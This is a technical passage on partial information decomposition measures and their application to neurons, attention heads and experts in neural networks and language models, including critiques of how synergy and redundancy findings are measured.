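In the two-bit copy, the measure that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014 gives 1 bit of unique information to each source. The measure is based on how a source can be used. Someone betting on the first half of the target wins every time by looking at X₁ but only half the time by looking at X₂, so X₁ must have information about the target that X₂ lacks. To calculate the amount, one considers every joint distribution that preserves how each source separately relates to the target. The unique information in X₁ is the least that X₁ adds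 to X₂ in any of these distributions. In the two-bit copy, the target determines both bits, so only the original distribution qualifies. Each source adds 1 bit to the other in that distribution, which leaves no redundancy or synergy.

This no longer seems obvious once we relabel the target's four values as A, B, C and D, because the target then has no first or second half. All that matters is which values each observation rules out. The two observations always rule out one value in common, as with the binary code in the previous section, and the shared exclusions measure counts this as 0.415 bits of redundancy.

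Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, start from synergy instead. They ask how much one can reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. Revealing whether the two bits differ conveys 1 bit about the pair and nothing about either bit alone, so they find 1 bit of synergy. They assign the other bit to the atom they loosely compare to redundancy.

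| Measure | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Rosas and colleagues (nearest equivalents) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two-bit copy matters in practice when the target is the units' own later state. Take two independent Gaussian units, each with a correlation of 0.8 between its present and next value. Each carries 0.74 bits about the pair's next state, and together they carry 1.47. MMI gives 0.74 bits of redundancy and 0.74 of synergy, while the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues gives each unit 0.74 bits of unique information. With this kind of target, synergy under MMI therefore isn't evidence that the units interact.

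The measures differ less when the target is a single number. Barrett's proof implies that, for two units and a Gaussian estimator, MMI then gives the same atoms as the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues.

### What shared exclusions count as redundant

The shared exclusions measure can also give negative atoms. For each outcome, it asks how our belief in the true target value y changes if we learn only that at least one of the two observations occurred:

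log₂ [ p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y) ].

The redundancy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes. In the exclusive-or example, suppose both bits are 0, so the target is 0. Knowing that X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0 leaves three equally likely cases, and the target is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the true value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues interpret the negative value as misinformation. The knowledge two observers share can be misleading even if each observer's own knowledge is merely uninformative.

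This changes the effect of recoding. The table shows how the exclusive-or bit decomposes for the three pairs of units from the previous section, first under any measure without negative atoms and then under shared exclusions.

| Units | Measure | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | No negative atoms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
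| V and W | No negative atoms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V and W | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
| Sum and difference | No negative atoms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and difference | Shared exclusions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With non-negative atoms, changing from X₁ and X₂ to V and W removes 1 bit of synergy. Under shared exclusions, the synergy stays at 0.415 bits and the redundancy rises by 1 bit. W then appears to share 0.415 bits with V, although W is independent of the target. The net synergy, S − R, falls from 1 to 0 in both cases.

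Continuous activations also require a choice of scale. In *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024) replace the probability that either observation occurred with the sum of the two probability densities. A density depends on the unit of measurement. For body height, the density per foot is about 30 times the density per centimeter, so changing the scale of one source changes how much it contributes to the sum. The theoretical version of the measure doesn't depend on scale, but this practical version can, so doubling one neuron's activity may change the atoms of the decomposition. When the variables' scales or distributions differ, Ehrlich and colleagues recommend first putting the variables on a comparable scale.

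### Why no measure has every desirable property

More research will not produce a measure that everyone should accept, because some of the properties that people want contradict each other. With three or more sources, Matthias and colleagues prove that no decomposition can have all of these:

- **Non-negative atoms.**
- **Independent identity.** Two independent sources share no information about a target that consists of just those two sources.
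- **Re-encoding invariance.** Relabelling the values of a source or of the target changes nothing.

The proof uses two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, and a third, X₃, that is their exclusive-or. Each bit is a source, and the target is all three together. Each source carries 1 bit of information about the target, which makes 3 bits in total, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy because any two of the sources determine the third. If the atoms are non-negative, at least one pair of sources must therefore share information. But the two sources in any pair are independent and together determine the target, so the target is a relabelled copy of that pair. Independent identity and re-encoding invariance then require that no pair shares information, which is a contradiction.

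Rauh and colleagues first proved a version of this result under stronger assumptions. Any two of the three properties are compatible, and with only two sources the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues has all three. But that measure doesn't provide a full decomposition for more than two sources. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, only three, including MMI, guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources, and those three all give positive redundancy for the two-bit copy. A researcher who moves from pairs of neurons to larger groups may therefore have to change measures, and this change may explain part of any difference between the two analyses.

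The second clash mentioned in the previous section, in which the chain rule for the target takes the place of independent identity, already occurs with two sources. Let the sources be independent bits X₁ and X₂, let V be their exclusive-or, and let the target be X₁ and V. If we start with X₁, the sources share no information about it, because X₂ is independent of it. Once we know X₁, the source X₁ provides no further information about V, so the total redundancy is 0. If we start with V, neither source alone provides any information about it, but once we know V, each source determines X₁, so they share 1 bit. Reversing the order of the target's parts therefore changes the redundancy from 0 to 1 bit.

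Allowing negative atoms isn't enough to avoid this. Matthias and colleagues show that a measure that satisfies the chain rule and re-encoding invariance must also violate one of two basic requirements. One is that a source with no information about the target shares none. The other is that two sources that each determine the target share all of the information about it. Shared exclusions violates the first, which is why W could share information with V.

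*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) goes further and abandons the usual scheme for arranging the atoms of many sources. It argues that with more than three sources, no decomposition built on that scheme can be consistent for every subset. This can't rule out every measure, since MMI still produces non-negative atoms that add up to the joint information, although it does so by assigning redundancy to independent bits. Matthias and colleagues defend keeping PID, partly because researchers have successfully trained networks by giving each neuron a goal defined by PID atoms. That shows the atoms can be useful in training, but it doesn't show which measure correctly describes an existing network.

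### Separating these choices from the choice of units

Two studies of the same layer and target may reach different results because they use different units, recorded signals or redundancy measures. Comparing the mutual informations helps to separate these explanations.

| What differs between the studies | Joint information | Net synergy | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy measure | Same | Same | Can differ |
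| Units, related by an invertible recoding | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Recorded signal | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |

Two decompositions can have the same joint and single-unit information but different atoms, because those quantities fix only net synergy, which is synergy minus redundancy (S − R). If the units and recorded signals are the same, a difference in the atoms must come from the redundancy measure. If the units differ, even a single measure can give different atoms, so one has to apply the same measure to both sets of units before deciding whether the units or the measure caused the difference. If the joint information differs between two invertible descriptions of a layer, the cause is the recording or the estimator. If the joint information is the same but net synergy differs, the cause could be either a change of units or the recording of lengths instead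 of vectors, so one has to hold the recording fixed before attributing the difference to the units.

Researchers can also report how much the redundancy measure could matter. Matthias and colleagues show that without negative atoms, the redundancy between two units must satisfy

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) ≤ R ≤ min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) },

and it cannot be below 0. For two units that carry 0.3 and 0.5 bits separately and 0.6 together, R must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. The synergy must lie between 0 and 0.1, so the choice among non-negative measures can change either atom by at most 0.1 bits. In the two-bit copy, the same choice can change them by a full bit.

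MMI always gives the most redundancy that any non-negative decomposition allows. It also gives the most synergy, because S − R is fixed. When synergy is positive under MMI, another measure may therefore give none, unless the net synergy (S − R) is positive.

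## What do decompositions over single neurons find, and how far do they scale?

A decomposition over two neurons has only four atoms, but a full decomposition with every neuron as a separate source is feasible only up to about five neurons. For larger layers, researchers sample neurons, merge them, or compute a summary that skips the individual atoms. Most of the studies below suggest that a class label becomes easier to read from single neurons in layers closer to a network's output. One study reports the opposite, and the findings depend heavily on the summary used.

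### From four atoms to millions

With three sources, information can be redundant between one source and a combination of the others. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent fair bits, S₃ is their exclusive-or, and the target Y equals S₃. Then S₃ alone determines Y, and so do S₁ and S₂ together. Ehrlich and colleagues write this atom as {3}{1,2}, listing only the smallest groups of sources that provide the information, because any group containing one of these provides it too.

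Each possible list is one atom, and three sources allow 18 of them.

| Smallest groups | Examples | Number of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one single source | {1}, {1}{2}, {3}{1,2} | 10 |
| Pairs only | {1,2}, {1,2}{1,3} | 7 |
| All three together | {1,2,3} | 1 |

A decomposition over five sources has 7,579 atoms, and one over six has more than 7.8 million. Five neurons form 31 different groups, so mutual information gives only 31 equations for the 7,579 unknowns. The remaining constraints must come from the redundancy measure.

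### How many neurons does it take to read the label?

Nobody can interpret thousands of atoms one by one, so Ehrlich and colleagues sort them by their degree of synergy, the size of the smallest group that provides the information:

m(α) = the smallest |a| among the groups a in the list α.

The atom {3}{1,2} has degree 1 because S₃ is enough, while {1,2}{3,4,5} has degree 2. Representational complexity, which earlier sections described as the average number of units one must observe together, weights each atom's degree by its size Π(α):

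C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(S₁,…,Sₙ;Y).

C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information and n if all of it requires the whole layer. Unique and redundant information both have degree 1, so C can't distinguish a layer whose neurons each carry different information from one whose neurons all carry the same information.

To measure C without approximation, Ehrlich and colleagues designed a network to fit the five-source limit. The network classifies MNIST's images of handwritten digits, and three of its seven layers contain only five neurons each. Each neuron can take eight values, which keeps the information finite. They trained 20 copies from different random starting weights for 100,000 passes through the training data. On average, the copies correctly classified 99.9% of the training images and 95.1% of new ones. For the decomposition, they used shared exclusions as the redundancy measure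 and the digit as the target, and treated the training images as the complete set of possible inputs.

C fell during training in all three layers and was lower in later layers. The information about the digit therefore became available from fewer neurons at a time.

One possible explanation is that the network copies the format of its output. The ten output neurons use a one-hot code, one neuron per digit, which has C = 1. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by training networks with four output neurons that encode the digit in binary, a code with C = 1.46 for ten equally likely digits. C in the hidden layers rose briefly after about 10 epochs and then dropped below 1.46, so the output format isn't the whole explanation.

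They also trained ten larger networks on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and decomposed the last two hidden layers, again with five neurons each. C stayed roughly level until about epoch 10 and then fell close to 1, with lower values in the later layer. These networks classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 68.9% of new ones, so a low C on training images doesn't mean a network generalizes well.

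Late in training, C was higher on test images than on training images. The gap was especially wide in five MNIST networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. In these networks, C peaked around epoch 200, then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest using C to study overfitting, but they draw no firm conclusion from these results.

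### How much of the fall in C comes from the redundancy measure?

C depends on how many values each neuron can take, even when the mutual information stays the same. For the exclusive-or of two on-off neurons, the shared exclusions atoms in the previous section give C = 1.42. Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 for two eight-level neurons when the target is the exclusive-or of whether each is above a threshold. In both cases, each neuron alone carries no information about the target and the pair carries 1 bit. C differs because the shared exclusions measure depends on exactly which values an observation rules out. It's therefore safest to compare C only between layers whose neurons have the same number of levels.

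The choice of measure matters even more for the one-hot code. As we saw earlier, MMI gives this code a higher value than shared exclusions does when there are four labels. With ten equally likely digits, the gap is much wider, with MMI giving 4.43 and shared exclusions giving 1.

So under MMI, the output layer that the network is trained to produce is itself fairly synergistic. We can't infer how C would have changed in the five-neuron layers, but the reported fall toward 1 may not occur under MMI.

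Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with an alternative by Reing and colleagues (2021), which uses the average extra information from observing k neurons instead of k − 1. Weighting each of these gains by k gives an average number of neurons, as C does. For the one-hot code it is also 4.43, because MMI and this alternative agree whenever the neurons are interchangeable. In the MNIST networks, the alternative fell only in the first epochs, stayed fairly high, and showed no consistent decrease from layer to layer. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer C because it rests on a full decomposition, but the comparison shows that the layer trend depends on how one averages.

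### Sampling neurons and merging them

Most layers have far more than five neurons. The shortcut of decomposing only a few randomly chosen neurons can give a result that is too high or too low.

The C computed from a sample of neurons is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the layer's C. It is too high if a neuron outside the sample provides the same information more easily. In the earlier example, where Y equals S₃, all three neurons together give C = 1 with non-negative atoms. If the sample contains only S₁ and S₂, the same bit looks purely synergistic and C = 2. The sampled C can also be too low, because a sample of two neurons cannot reveal information that requires three. If Y is 1 exactly when an odd number of three independent bits are 1, no pair carries any information about Y. The C of a sampled pair then omits this bit and reflects only any easier information in the pair.

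Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on a ten-neuron layer of MNIST networks whose neurons had four activation levels. They drew 26 random samples of five neurons in each of 20 networks. C still fell during training, but it varied widely between samples.

Merging gives a bound because it leaves no neuron out. Suppose we divide the layer into groups of d neurons and treat each group as one source. Take any atom and let m be the smallest number of neurons that provide it. Those m neurons belong to at most m groups, so at most m groups are needed. Conversely, if k groups are enough, then the dk neurons inside them are enough too, so m is at most dk. Averaging over all atoms gives

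C(merged) ≤ C ≤ d × C(merged).

For example, if we merge ten neurons into five pairs and find C(merged) = 1.2, the true C lies between 1.2 and 2.4. Without merging, we would know only that it lies between 1 and 10.

The bound is less useful for tracking change. If C(merged) falls from 1.8 to 1.2 during training, the possible range for C moves from 1.8–3.6 to 1.2–2.4. These ranges overlap, so C might have stayed at 2 throughout. The bound proves that C fell only if C(merged) falls by more than a factor of d. When Ehrlich and colleagues merged random pairs in their ten-neuron layer, C(merged) decreased over training, much as C had in the five-neuron layers. This suggests that C also fell in the ten-neuron layer, but the bound alone doesn't prove it.

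The bound is very loose for wide layers. Merging 1,000 neurons into five groups gives d = 200, so C(merged) = 1.2 allows any C from 1.2 to 240. The averaging step in the proof also assumes that no atom is negative. The shared-exclusions measure that Ehrlich and colleagues used doesn't guarantee this, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

### Two averages that need no redundancy measure

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, avoid the atoms by computing averages over them that mutual information alone determines. The average degree of redundancy is

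r = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

If three neurons each provide a piece of information on their own, that piece appears in three of the single-neuron terms. The sum therefore counts each atom once for every neuron that provides it on its own. The average of these counts is r, with synergistic information counted as zero.

The average degree of vulnerability is instead based on what disappears when one neuron is missing:

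v = Σ [ I(all neurons;Y) − I(all except Xⱼ;Y) ] / I(all neurons;Y).

This counts each atom once for every neuron whose loss would remove it. In the picture experiment from the first section, X₁ and X₂ are copies of each other and X₃ is independent. Each of the three carries 1 bit of the 2-bit picture, so r = 3/2. Only the loss of X₃ removes information, so v = 1/2.

For five neurons, computing r and v requires 11 mutual informations instead of 7,579 atoms, and this number grows linearly with layer size. If no atom is negative, r below 1 implies some synergy and r above 1 implies some redundancy. To show that most of the information is redundant, r must exceed (n + 1)/2 for n neurons, or 3 for five neurons, because a small amount of information shared by every neuron can raise the average a lot.

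"Invariant" here means that r and v don't depend on the redundancy measure, though they still depend on the units, as the earlier example of the exclusive-or bit and its recodings shows.

| Units | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 2 |
| V and W | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 2 | 0 |

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks similar to the ones above, with three five-neuron layers and eight-level neurons. With the digit as the target, r rose sharply in the first epoch, then leveled off in the first two layers and kept rising in the last. Vulnerability (v) fell over training, and later layers had higher r and lower v. This supports the main result of Ehrlich and colleagues without relying on shared exclusions. The two results are not quite the same, though, because r can rise without changing C when information already available from one neuron becomes available from several.

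They suggest that later layers have spare capacity. A later layer contains no more information about the image than an earlier one, so if both have the same number of neurons, the later layer can store the remaining information several times.

To test larger layers, they used autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They used images of faces, with the input image as the target and every activation as a source. With 128 neurons in the narrow layer, the reconstructing layers had higher r than layers of the same size before the narrow layer, and vulnerability was zero everywhere, up to numerical error. Among narrow layers with only 12 to 20 neurons, smaller ones were less redundant, and the largest ended up least vulnerable.

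The zero vulnerability at 128 neurons is expected given the layer's size. Eight-level neurons can hold 3 bits each, or 384 bits in total, while 20 bits are enough to tell a million images apart, so losing one neuron barely matters. The same problem affects any wide layer analyzed on a finite dataset. Once the layer identifies every image, its joint information has reached its maximum and v is zero whatever the network has learned. The amount of data then still limits the analysis, even though the number of atoms no longer does.

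### Does synergy rise or fall toward the output?

Amjad, Liu and Geiger had earlier reached a similar conclusion from single neurons alone in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018). For each setup, they trained 50 networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST or a similar collection of clothing images. They recorded only whether each neuron was above a threshold. Neurons in the second hidden layer carried more information about the class than neurons in the first. The trend was weaker in larger networks trained on CIFAR10.

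Under the data processing inequality, however, the second layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the first. If the information in individual neurons grows while the total does not, the neurons must overlap more. The numerator of r then rises while its denominator doesn't. This argument isn't conclusive, because the inequality need not hold for activations that an analyst thresholds afterwards.

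Ablation results support the same reading. In the clothing networks, setting the 50 least informative neurons in the second hidden layer to zero barely affected accuracy. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy classification, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, report the opposite trend. They trained 20 MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and found mostly redundancy in the first hidden layer and mostly synergy in the last. Their summary was the O-information, which nets redundancy against synergy in a set of n variables Z:

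Ω(Z) = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ) ].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For two neurons and a label, Ω equals redundancy minus synergy (R − S), which is net synergy with the sign reversed. It is −1 when the label is the exclusive-or of the two neurons and +1 when both neurons copy the label. Like net synergy, Ω can be 0 even when redundancy and synergy are both large.

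A more important difference is that the O-information has no target. Clauw and colleagues include the label as one more variable alongside the neurons, so relationships among the neurons count even if they have nothing to do with the label. For example, three neurons that copy the same bit, together with an unrelated label, give Ω = +1, though the neurons carry no information about the label. Neurons in the first layer may well respond to the same strokes and patches of ink. That would register as redundancy, but the information about which digit it is could still be spread across many neurons, so the two findings about the first layer would be compatible.

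Clauw and colleagues also searched each layer for its most redundant and most synergistic groups of neurons, rather than describing the layer as a whole. They computed Ω for every group of six neurons (38,760 groups in a layer of 20), kept the groups with the lowest and highest values, and enlarged them one neuron at a time. A layer that is redundant overall can still contain a highly synergistic group. They used the same search in every layer, so the search alone doesn't explain the trend from redundancy to synergy.

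Their estimator may also contribute to this result. It maps each variable onto a Gaussian distribution and then applies the formulas for Gaussian variables. These formulas miss an exclusive-or and can treat the digits as points on an ordered scale. If they do, a neuron that distinguishes 5 from all other digits would seem to carry little information.

| Study | Summary | Toward later layers |
|---|---|---|
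| Amjad and colleagues | Information in single neurons | Rises, which suggests more redundancy |
| Clauw and colleagues | O-information of the most extreme groups | Changes from redundant to synergistic |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | C under shared exclusions | Falls |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | r and v | r rises and v falls |

Clauw and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that information in single neurons can't reveal synergy. That is true, but it doesn't apply to r and v, which include the layer's joint information. Computing r and v on their 20-neuron layers would show whether the conflict comes from the networks or from the O-information.

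They also offer evidence that the synergistic groups matter. When they kept only the most synergistic group in each layer and retrained it from reset weights, accuracy dropped less than with neurons chosen at random or by their individual information. But choosing neurons individually can select duplicates. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two identical neurons that both rank highly, although one is unnecessary. The synergistic groups may have done better mainly because they contain fewer duplicates.

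Findings about training also differ somewhat. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, decomposed pairs of neurons in Boltzmann machines, networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. According to *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), the neurons first acquired redundant information and later specialized in unique information. Both kinds have degree 1, so this change would not affect C, and the finding is consistent with the results of Ehrlich and colleagues. It is less consistent with the results of Gutknecht and colleagues, in whose classifiers r did not fall later in training. The type of network or the use of pairs could explain this difference. Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that C is high early in training, when an analysis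 of pairs misses the most.

### Do synergistic neurons combine information?

Training on several tasks seems to increase synergy. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks, most with two layers of ten neurons. They used MMI to decompose the information that pairs of neurons carried about the whole next layer, rather than about a class label. They averaged over the pairs and divided each atom by the pair's total information.

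One set of networks learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. Training with dropout increased redundancy on both tasks. Ablating neurons one by one did more damage when it started with the most synergistic neurons than with the least synergistic, especially in the exclusive-or networks, which stayed fragile even after training with dropout. The copying networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone.

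In a simulated 3D world, agents learned to use the types of barrier around them to find a reward. Synergy rose when agents that had learned an exclusive-or of two barriers moved on to a three-barrier version, although they never fully mastered it. Synergy did not rise when the new task only required walking further.

A third experiment used recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. The networks had to decide which of two signals was stronger, and the signals came through one of two input channels. Networks that learned two tasks at once had more synergy if the tasks used different channels than if they used the same one. When the channels differed, training on the tasks one after the other produced less synergy than training on both at once, but also lower accuracy, because the networks partly forgot the earlier task. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy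 helps networks integrate information from different sources.

This conclusion is doubtful because the target can be a copy of the inputs. Suppose one neuron carries a bit from one channel, another carries an independent bit from the other channel, and the next layer copies both, as in the two-bit copy from the previous section. MMI assigns 1 of the 2 bits (50%) to synergy, although nothing has been combined. If both neurons carry the same bit from one channel, synergy is 0%. Processing two channels separately can therefore raise the measured synergy without any integration.

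Proca and colleagues repeated their analyses with Williams and Beer's original measure and found consistent results. But that measure also gives 1 bit of synergy for the two-bit copy, so it would produce the same error. The measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, which gives none, would be a better check. Another would be to use the correct decision as the target, since it is a single variable.

Another, simpler explanation for the ablation result is that some of the least synergistic neurons may have been inactive. Under MMI, a pair's synergy is the information that the less informative neuron adds to the other's. A neuron that never fires adds none, so it has no synergy with any partner, and removing it has no effect. Ranking neurons by their individual information as well would show whether synergy predicts the damage from ablation better than individual information does.

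### Redundancy and corrupted images

Researchers can also study full-sized networks by using pairs of neurons. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* did this for six well-known image classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The sources were pairs of neurons sampled from each network's last pooling layer, which summarizes the image shortly before the final decision, and the target was the image's class. The researchers sorted activations into ten bins, applied MMI, and divided each atom by the pair's joint information to get redundancy, synergy and uniqueness rates.

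They measured these rates on clean images and then tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, snow, fog and other corruptions at four levels of severity. On both CIFAR10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the higher a network's redundancy rate, the less its accuracy varied, and this held across all six networks. Accuracy tended to vary more in networks with higher synergy rates, but less consistently. The uniqueness rate was associated with accuracy on clean and mildly corrupted images.

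A perfect reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since six networks can be ordered in 720 ways. But the networks differ in depth, width and design. ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which had high redundancy, both have connections that skip layers, and these could make a network robust for reasons other than redundancy.

MMI also changes what the rates mean. Under MMI, unique information is the difference between the amounts of information the two neurons carry separately. A high uniqueness rate therefore means only that one neuron is much more informative than the other, not that either has specialized in something the other lacks. A high redundancy rate means that each neuron alone carries much of the information the pair carries together, though the two may respond to different images.

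The study's explanation for its result is that a network with overlapping neurons can tolerate losing some of them. This makes sense when neurons fail independently, as they do under dropout. But blur or fog changes the whole image and can disturb all the overlapping neurons at once. Redundancy would then help only if the neurons got the same information from different aspects of the image, and MMI can't show whether they do.

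Limited data may have inflated the synergy rates. Two neurons with ten bins each and 100 classes have 10,000 possible combinations of values, but the standard ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, or 5,000 for 100 classes. When most combinations occur once or never, chance patterns look like information. This inflates the estimate of joint information much more than the single-neuron estimates, so synergy appears too high and redundancy too low. The size of the bias depends on how many bins a network's neurons use, which can differ between the six networks. CIFAR10 is less prone to this bias because it has 1,000 combinations and 10,000 test images, so the matching result there makes it unlikely that the bias explains everything.

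A stronger test would change redundancy within a single architecture, for example by training copies of ResNet50 with different amounts of dropout. It would then check whether the more redundant copies are more robust to corrupted images. Dropout may affect robustness in other ways, so the test would also need copies that reach the same redundancy by another method.

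## What do decompositions over attention heads, experts and input modalities find?

A language model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons but only a few hundred attention heads, so researchers can study every pair of heads instead of a sample. A 2026 study does this and reports that synergy between heads peaks in a model's middle layers. In models that take both images and text as input, other researchers treat the image and the text as the two sources. These studies use "synergy" to refer to different quantities.

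### Decomposing two heads over time

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, compare language models with the human brain. Luppi and colleagues had found in 2022 that synergy in the brain is highest in regions linked to complex thought, while redundancy dominates the regions that handle sensation and movement. To look for a similar pattern in language models, the new study uses a time-lagged PID, in which the target is the units' own later state. For two heads, the joint information is

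I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1)),

where t counts the tokens that the model generates.

The target now has two parts, like the source, so we can ask how the pair of heads holds a piece of information at one token and how it holds the same piece at the next. The pair can hold it in four ways at each token (redundantly, in the first head only, in the second head only, or synergistically), which makes 16 atoms. For example, information that is unique to X₁ at one token and unique to X₂ at the next has moved from the first head to the second. Mediano and colleagues call this scheme integrated information decomposition, or ΦID.

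Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only two of the 16 atoms. Persistent synergy is information that the pair holds synergistically at both tokens, and persistent redundancy is information that it holds redundantly at both. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The categories range from correcting grammar and doing simple arithmetic to writing dialogue that shows empathy.
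2. The model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At each token they recorded the length of every head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a model with experts, they recorded the length of each expert's output instead.
3. For every pair of heads or experts, they computed persistent synergy and persistent redundancy and averaged both over tokens and prompts.
4. They averaged each head's values over all the pairs that include it.
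5. They ranked the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtracted the second rank from the first.

The resulting score was highest in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, and lower near the input and output. The study calls the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether training creates this pattern by analyzing checkpoints saved during Pythia-1B's training. In the earliest checkpoints, the scores had no clear pattern across layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually, so the transformer's design alone doesn't produce it. The researchers suggest that the core may be a marker of competence, but almost everything else about the model also changes during training.

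The scores are relative, because differences between ranks always add up to zero over all heads. Some heads therefore count as synergistic in any model, even one where every head has ten times as much redundancy as synergy. The result shows that middle-layer heads are more synergistic than other heads in the same model, but it doesn't show that they have more synergy than redundancy.

### Heads that never interact can look synergistic

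The two-bit copy showed that MMI can assign synergy to unrelated units. This problem is worse in a time-lagged PID. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two atoms and gives the formula. The information that a pair holds in one way now and in another way later is calculated as the smallest mutual information between any current group and any later group.

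Suppose two heads hold independent fair bits, and each head keeps its own bit at the next token. The formula gives these values, in bits:

| Now ↓ / Next → | Either head | First head | Second head | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Persistent synergy is what remains of the bottom right entry after removing everything available in simpler ways. To compute it, one reverses the signs in the "first head" and "second head" rows, then in the matching columns, and adds up the table. The four rows contribute 1, 0, 0 and 1, for a total of 2 bits. All of the joint information therefore counts as persistent synergy, although the heads never interact. The other atoms, some positive and some negative, sum to zero.

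The same calculation for three other pairs gives:

| What happens from one token to the next | Joint information | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head keeps its own independent bit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The heads swap their independent bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both bits are redrawn, but whether they match stays the same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads keep a copy of the same bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

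Only the third pair holds information that can't be obtained from a single head, yet it scores half as much as the pair that never interacts. The same thing happens with continuous signals. For the two independent Gaussian units from earlier, each with a correlation of 0.8 between its present and next values, persistent synergy is the full 1.47 bits.

More generally, if two independent heads carry a₁ and a₂ bits about their own next values, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller of a₁ and a₂. A head therefore gets a high score if its output length changes slowly and independently of the other heads, and a low score if its output length rises and falls with theirs. The synergistic core may be just the part of the model where heads behave most independently. Training could also produce this independence, so the Pythia result doesn't rule out that explanation.

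This assumes that the core study used MMI. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure, but Riedl and Rosas state that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. Both measures have this flaw, so the concern applies either way.

A simple check would be to pair one head's record from one prompt with another head's record from a different prompt. This removes any interaction between the heads but keeps each head's persistence. If the middle layers still scored highest, the pattern would not be evidence of integration. Riedl and Rosas describe a similar precaution in Riedl's study of groups of AI agents, which compared measured synergy with a baseline that accounts for persistence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison for heads.

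The study has three other limitations. It records only the lengths of the heads' output vectors, which leaves out their directions, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. It relates heads at one token to heads at the next, but a head in layer 20 also receives the output of a head in layer 5 while the model is still processing the same token. It considers only pairs of heads, so it can't detect information that requires three or more.

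### Do the high-scoring heads matter more?

Even if the score doesn't measure integration, it could still identify important heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads (or experts) one after another, starting with the highest scores, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They fed the ablated model text written by the intact model so that early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, ablating in this order changed the probabilities more than ablating in a random order.

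A larger change doesn't necessarily make the answer worse, so they also tested accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They added random noise to the weights of the highest-scoring 25% of heads, to those of the most redundant heads, or to those of randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most with noise in the high-scoring heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

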